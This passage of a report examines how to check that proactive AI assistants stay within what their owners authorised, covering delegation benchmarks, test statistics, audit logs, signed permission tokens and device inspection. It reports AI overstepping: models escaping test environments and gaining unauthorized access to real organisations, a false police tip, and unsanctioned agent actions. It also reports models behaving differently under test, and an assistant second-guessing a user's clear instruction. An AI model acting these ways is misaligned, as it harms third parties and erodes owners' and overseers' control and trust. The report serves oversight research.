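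In 34.8 percent of all the screenshot cases, Ding and colleagues' system stayed silent when it should have recommended something. A low false-trigger rate can hide this kind of failure. TongUI-7B, another model they tested, had a lower false-trigger rate than GPT-5.5 (18.10 against 23.84 percent), but it handled only 4.18 percent of cases correctly. Developers therefore need to report missed needs alongside false triggers.

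A model can also hold back too much by asking needless questions. OpenAI warns that if the agreed scope is too narrow, users will have to confirm trivial actions and may get used to approving everything. Anthropic found this approval fatigue in its testers.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it is to decide when an assistant should hold back. A user tells the assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete promotional emails from the past six months. In the recommended answer, the assistant offers to show her the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. The list is useful because the assistant has to guess which newsletters she reads. But she asked for the promotions to be deleted, so by offering to archive them, the assistant questions a decision she has already made. A model trained on many such examples might learn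 to second-guess clear instructions.

Rewarding questions would not fix this, since a model could earn the reward by asking about everything. In research on coding assistants, Tang and colleagues also note that detecting a gap in a request, asking a useful question and using the answer are separate difficulties. Training could instead use pairs of nearly identical situations. In one, the owner has authorized her assistant to book a table for up to $100, and it should book without asking. In the other, she has only mentioned that she would like to eat out, and it should ask. A model that always asks or always acts would get one situation in each pair wrong, so it would have to learn to check for permission.

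### Can training replace outside limits?

Training alone is not enough, because even a well-trained assistant makes too many mistakes. Suppose that 200 times a day, an assistant considers stepping in when it should stay silent. At Ding and colleagues' overall false-trigger rate of 7.21 percent, it would interrupt unnecessarily about 14 times a day, or three or four times at their lowest rate, which was for text. That many errors would be only annoying if they were suggestions, but intolerable if they were unauthorized payments.

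Better training would reduce these errors, but a model can't learn from training what a particular person has permitted. For that, the assistant needs a reliable record of its owner's permissions, and training can only teach it to consult and respect that record.

Outside limits can't replace training either. A software rule can stop an assistant from sending any email, but it can't determine whether a permitted reminder would be welcome during a funeral. Claude Code's built-in controls also can't enforce most of the security rules that developers write for it, so people depend on the model's judgement or on another model that checks it. A restrained model also makes fewer requests, which leaves its owner more attention for the ones that matter.

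The two kinds of protection work best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model attempts something unauthorized in 2 percent of tasks, and an outside check stops 90 percent of those attempts. If the failures are unrelated, about 0.2 percent of tasks will end in an unauthorized action. But if the check is itself a model, as in Claude Code's auto mode, both models may misread the same vague instruction. A spending cap doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on interpreting what the owner meant.

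OpenAI similarly explains that its Model Spec covers only the model, and that the whole product also needs monitoring and other layers of protection. Ding and colleagues recommend that users be able to choose which signals a phone assistant may read, turn off its suggestions in particular apps and limit how many it makes each day. Control over the signals matters most for bystanders, because even a model that holds back still picks up their speech unless something outside the model turns off the microphone.

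## How can anyone check that a system stayed within its authorization?

Testers, auditors and outsiders can each check part of a maker's claim that its always-on assistant never goes beyond what its owner has permitted. Before release, a tester can put the assistant through staged situations and count the violations, but this doesn't show what it later did in a particular home. Once people are using the assistant, an auditor can read the records of what it did, but these cover only what the software logged. Someone with no access to the model or the records can still buy the device, talk near it and measure what it sends. This can detect a recording, but not whether anyone agreed to it.

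### Testing whether an agent knows when to ask

AuthorizationBench counts how often agents overstep while they carry out tasks. With fewer resources, researchers can instead show a model a proposed action, ask whether it should go ahead, and compare the answer with people's judgments. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) investigated how much such a comparison proves.

The benchmark, published in October 2026, has 156 short scenarios. Each contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

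Most of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, each designed to vary only one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting to 3 p.m. In one version, the user has told the agent to move it, but in the other she has only asked it to look for conflicts and report back.

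Pochampally ran ten models five times on every scenario and compared their choices with the majority view of three computer-science students. The models agreed with the majority between 50.6 and 73.4 percent of the time. Pochampally then wrote a crude keyword rule. It asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact, asks for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. It agreed with the majority 69.1 percent of the time, more often than eight of the ten models.

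But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded to the change in 22 to 34. Pochampally wrote the rule as a deliberate counterexample after seeing the scenarios, so comparing its score with the models' isn't fair. It still shows that a system can score well while ignoring most of the differences that should matter. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model with the highest agreement, acted just as often when the stakes were high as when they were low.

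The results also depended on how Pochampally asked the question. The models judged 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats, which reordered or reworded the options or left them out. Each model's largest change across formats in how often it chose to act ranged from 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. A developer could make some models look far more careful than other testers would find them by trying several formats and publishing the results from the most flattering one.

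When the models had to carry out the same 48 scenarios as tasks, using simulated tools, every one of them stopped to ask the user less often than it had when judging. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 32.5 to 20 percent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The models could ask a question at any point, but the tasks did not show them the proposed action or mention permission, so Pochampally can't tell which difference caused the drop. Nobody reminds an assistant at work to consider permission before each step either, so its answers about hypothetical actions are weak evidence of what it will do.

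Models did much better with explicit rules. Pochampally gave three models written policies that settled each case. Their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was between 97.3 and 100 percent, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. This is a good reason to give an assistant a clear record of its permissions, such as the permission ledger, although the cases were simple and artificial. Like Qu and colleagues' results, it also suggests that testers should run each situation both with and without a written rule.

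The students' answers are a weak standard for judging the models. All three students agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, and each gave a different answer on 7. They also treated the scope of a request more loosely than the models did. When the user had not asked for the action, the models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the students' votes for acting fell only from 81 to 53 percent. In 8 of the 12 pairs about scope, most of the students would still have let the agent go ahead. A model can therefore lose marks for declining to move a meeting it was only supposed to check, even though AuthorizationBench would treat moving it as a violation.

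Every scenario in DelegationBench begins with an instruction. To test a system that acts without being asked, a tester would have to connect it to a realistic mailbox, give it no tasks, and record over several weeks everything it did and every time it considered acting but did not.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an assistant completes n test runs without a violation. If it violates its authorization with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, testers usually set this chance to 5 percent:

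(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n test runs without a violation, the 95 percent upper bound on its violation rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers use the same formula when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains. After 300 clean runs, a tester can conclude that the rate is probably below 1 in 100. Showing that it is probably below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. If one run contains a violation, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4,700 runs to show that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

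A rate of 1 overstep in 1,000 steps may still be too high. An assistant that takes 40 steps a day would overstep about once every 25 days, and a million such assistants would overstep about 40,000 times a day.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that tests of ordinary size provide good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. If agents overstep as often as they did in AuthorizationBench, a few dozen runs will usually reveal it. But a system that fails once in 10,000 runs has an 81 percent chance of completing 2,100 test runs without a failure.

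The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and they rarely are. Testers often write a modest number of situations and produce many variants of each, and an agent that handles one variant correctly will probably handle the others too. Kaur describes a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants of each situation and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated. Suppose a tester writes 120 situations with 25 variants each, and ρ is 0.1. The 3,000 runs are then equivalent to only about 880 independent ones, so finding no violations supports a bound of roughly 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 1,000.

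*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested each prompt three times on several models. In 81.7 percent of the combinations of prompt and model, none of the attempts failed, while a small group of prompts produced most of the failures. A tester whose prompts include none of that small group could repeat them thousands of times and learn very little about the risk of failure.

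A clean result also applies only to violations the test can detect. If the judge catches 80 percent of them, the bound on the true rate rises to 3/(0.8n), and the tester needs 3,750 clean runs instead of 3,000 for the same bound. Kaur recommends first running the test on a model known to misbehave, to measure how often the test catches it. The test situations must resemble real use, and Summer Yue's small test inbox did not. Some models behave differently when they detect they are being tested.

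Published results often leave out the numbers needed for any of these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a failure rate reported as 0 percent doesn't establish that there were no failures if the number of runs or the rounding rule is missing. Four failures in 1,000 runs is a rate of 0.4 percent, which also rounds to 0 percent.

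Testers can greatly reduce the number of runs they need by deliberately making the failure more common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that 2,000 runs per model typically produced no failures, so developers could not tell whether extra training had made a model safer. It proposes measuring the failure under conditions where it happens often, then using that measurement to estimate the rate under normal conditions. The estimate is reliable only if the relationship between the two conditions holds.

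### What a log has to hold

Even a very good test result doesn't help an owner who wants to know why her dental appointment has moved. For that she needs a record of the particular action. An activity log that only lists "appointment rescheduled" is not enough, because it doesn't connect the action to anything she agreed to. A more useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | What an auditor can check |
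|---|---|---|
| Grant | "Reschedule personal appointments", given by the owner on 3 November | Whether she had permitted actions of this kind |
| Purpose | Resolving clashes in her calendar | Whether the assistant used the grant for something else |
| Expiry | 31 December, not revoked | Whether the grant was still valid |
| Trigger | A new meeting on Friday at 10 a.m. | What the assistant knew, and whether anyone had asked it to act |
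| Action | Emailed the dentist and accepted Tuesday at 9 a.m. | Whether the action fits the grant, and who received what |
| Alternatives | Stay silent, ask her, or draft the email | Whether a less drastic step was available |

The log should preserve the grant as it stood when the assistant acted, because the owner may change her settings later. The alternatives to acting, such as waiting or checking with her, matter most for proactive actions. An auditor can compare an ordered action with the order, but when the assistant decided on its own to act, the auditor also has to ask why it didn't choose one of those alternatives. For the same reason, the log should include some decisions to stay silent.

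Software outside the model should write the factual fields, and the model should be unable to edit them. A model can describe the alternatives it considered, but its description may not match what determined its choice. The reply Yue's agent gave her afterwards had this weakness. An auditor should rely on the recorded messages, payments and file changes to establish what happened, and treat such explanations as the agent's own account.

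### Signed proof of permission

A log on the owner's side doesn't help the dentist, who receives an email from an assistant and can't tell whether the patient authorized it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that the agent can show to outsiders. The credential builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another or let a calendar app read their bookings.

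The credential combines three digital tokens. One identifies the user and comes from an identity provider such as Google. Another identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The third, the delegation token, records what the user allows the agent to do. It refers to the other two tokens and specifies when the permission expires or how to check whether the user has revoked it. It can also include an address where services should record the agent's actions.

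Suppose a traveller wants her assistant to book a flight for up to $500 before Sunday. She signs in to the identity provider, registers the assistant and signs a delegation token with those limits. The assistant presents the token to the airline. The airline checks her signature, which would no longer match if anyone had changed the token, then checks that the permission is still valid and that the fare is within the limit. If the assistant tries to buy a $3,400 ticket, the airline can refuse, even if the assistant has concluded that she would want it.

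Few people would write such limits in a formal language. South and colleagues suggest that a user describe them in ordinary words, such as access to the folders for one project but not to its financial records. A language model would translate this into precise rules, and the user would check the rules before they took effect. She may miss a mistake, especially in a long list, but she has to catch it only once. Ordinary software then applies the rules without interpreting what she meant.

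South and colleagues recommend basing authorization rules mainly on resources, such as files, accounts and websites, because software can enforce those limits reliably. Rules about tasks are harder to write. A valid token can prove that an agent had permission to change files in a folder, but an auditor still needs the log to check whether deleting a particular file served the user's purpose.

The credential is also designed for agents that deal with a service. When a watch summarises a conversation in a café, no service such as an airline is there to ask for a token. The barista is the one who might refuse to have the conversation summarised, but the token would carry only the wearer's signature.

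### Searching the records afterwards

Developers already keep detailed transcripts of what models read, wrote and did during their tests. Reviewing them can uncover violations that nobody noticed at the time. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for cases in which a model could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organisations across six runs. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything.

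If Anthropic had read only a random sample of 3,000 runs, it would have had about an 88 percent chance of missing all six. A developer looking for rare violations therefore has to search nearly all of its runs, which in practice means using software to pick out suspicious ones for people to read.

Anthropic identified all three incidents by the second day of its search, but the earliest dated from April, so the records had been available for months before anyone looked. The review also covered only cybersecurity tests, so it missed the false murder tip that a Claude model had sent to the Philadelphia police in a different test five days before the review started.

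Anthropic was also checking its own work, and said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation that would have access to all the transcripts. Government bodies can run their own tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' agents in 122 runs of a fictional scenario. That figure can't be compared with six runs in 141,006, because the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and counted actions instead of runs.

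Test transcripts are relatively easy to review because the people in them are mostly invented. Reviewing customers' records in a similar way would expose their private messages and those of everyone who had written to them.

### Inspecting the device

Outsiders can check some claims about a listening device without its maker's help. The best-known methods come from 2020 research on smart speakers. The devices and software have since changed, so the results are out of date, but the methods are still useful.

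Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television to seven speakers that used assistants from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. They repeated this twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up, a router captured its internet traffic, and the researchers compared both with the logs of recordings that Amazon and Google showed their users. The light indicated that the speaker was listening for a command, the traffic indicated that it was sending audio, and an entry in the log indicated that the company had stored the audio. If a speaker sent audio that did not appear in the log, the log was an incomplete record of what had left the room, though this alone would not prove that the company had stored the audio.

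Dubois and colleagues found no evidence that the speakers recorded constantly. The highest rate of mistaken activations was 0.95 an hour, by Google's speaker during *The West Wing*. For some devices, a tenth of the mistaken activations lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to capture something private. Amazon's and Google's logs matched the activations the researchers had detected, but they could not check Apple's and Microsoft's assistants this way because those assistants did not let users see their stored recordings. Most of the mistaken activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of repeated trials, so an inspector who played each programme once would have missed many of them.

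In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) tested 11 smart speakers and collected more than 1,000 sounds that accidentally activated them. They also gained full control of an Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic, which confirmed that it sent audio only while its light was on. Traffic patterns suggested the same for the other speakers, except one from Xiaomi that appeared to upload some doubtful sounds with the light off. Even when Amazon's servers rejected a false activation, the Echo had already sent them at least a second or two of speech.

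These methods work less well on a device that turns speech into text. An hour of compressed speech might take up about 10 megabytes, but a transcript would need only about 50 kilobytes. An inspector could easily spot the audio in a device's encrypted traffic, but the text could be mistaken for a routine update. The inspector also can't tell from the traffic whether a phone deleted the audio after transcribing it.

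An inspector could test a watch like Apple's with planted conversations instead. Actors at the next table would mention invented facts, such as an unusual surname or a trip to a particular town, and the inspector would search the wearer's summaries for them. Joseph Cox's day in a café was an informal version of this test. Repeating it in enough places would measure how often the watch picks up strangers' conversations. The inspector would still need access to the maker's servers to find information that the maker kept but did not show the wearer.

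Physical limits are easier to verify than promises about software. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes a prototype called MeMic, which turns on its microphone only when a motion sensor detects vibration from the wearer's speech. An inspector could confirm that the microphone stays off when only other people are talking, though it would still pick up anyone who spoke at the same time as the wearer.

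There is no settled list of what such an inspection should measure. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) suggests several measures for smart glasses, including how often people recognise that the device is recording, how often it violates their consent, whether deletion works and how complete its audit records are. A maker could publish these figures for each product.

### Bystanders cannot see the log

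Every record described so far belongs to the owner, the maker or a service that the agent dealt with. The barista whose chat ends up in a customer's summary has no account to look it up with, so even a system with an excellent log can leave the people it affects with no way to complain.

To let the barista search for recordings of himself, the maker would need the same index of non-users as for Tom's requests for deletion, and would have to check that he was the barista. The watch could instead broadcast a code that nearby phones store, which he could later use to ask the maker what the watch had recorded at that time. This would avoid the index, but it would reveal the wearer's presence to strangers, and the barista would still need a phone that supports the system.

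An independent inspector is a more realistic substitute. The inspector could stage test conversations and examine a sample of the maker's records on behalf of everyone who can't. These checks could show that a product often summarises strangers, which a regulator could act on. The barista still wouldn't learn what a particular customer's watch had written about him.

### A full log is itself surveillance

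A record of everything an assistant heard, read and considered would be the most complete proof that it respected its limits, but keeping that record would be more intrusive than most of the actions it was meant to check. *VisionClaw* (2026), which connected an OpenClaw agent to Meta's glasses and automatically logged every voice command, action and reply, shows the problem on a small scale. Only four members of the research team used the system in daily life, partly because constant capture raised privacy concerns.

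The log also creates risks for the owner. An employer could use an assistant's records to monitor the employee who works with it, and an abusive partner could read them to find out where the owner has been. Signed credentials also create a trail, and South and colleagues warn that an identity provider could follow a person's agents from one service to another and become a "single point of surveillance". They note that another type of credential would reduce this risk by letting an agent reveal only the details a service needs.

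A log of recording activity could show when the microphone was on, which setting allowed it, and where the resulting text went, without including the words themselves. An auditor could then detect that a watch set to "only at work" had been recording on a Sunday. But the auditor could not tell from the log that the watch had summarised someone else's therapy session, or whether the summary was accurate.

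The log needs to record actions in more detail, because an auditor can't judge an email without knowing what it disclosed. It could keep the text for a few weeks, encrypted so that the maker can't read it without the owner's help. After that, it could keep only the grant, the time, the recipient and a fingerprint of the message, which is a short code calculated from the text. If the recipient later produces a copy, an auditor can use the fingerprint to check that it matches the original. If every copy is gone, no one can reconstruct the message from the fingerprint, so a complaint that arrives after the deletion date may be impossible to settle.
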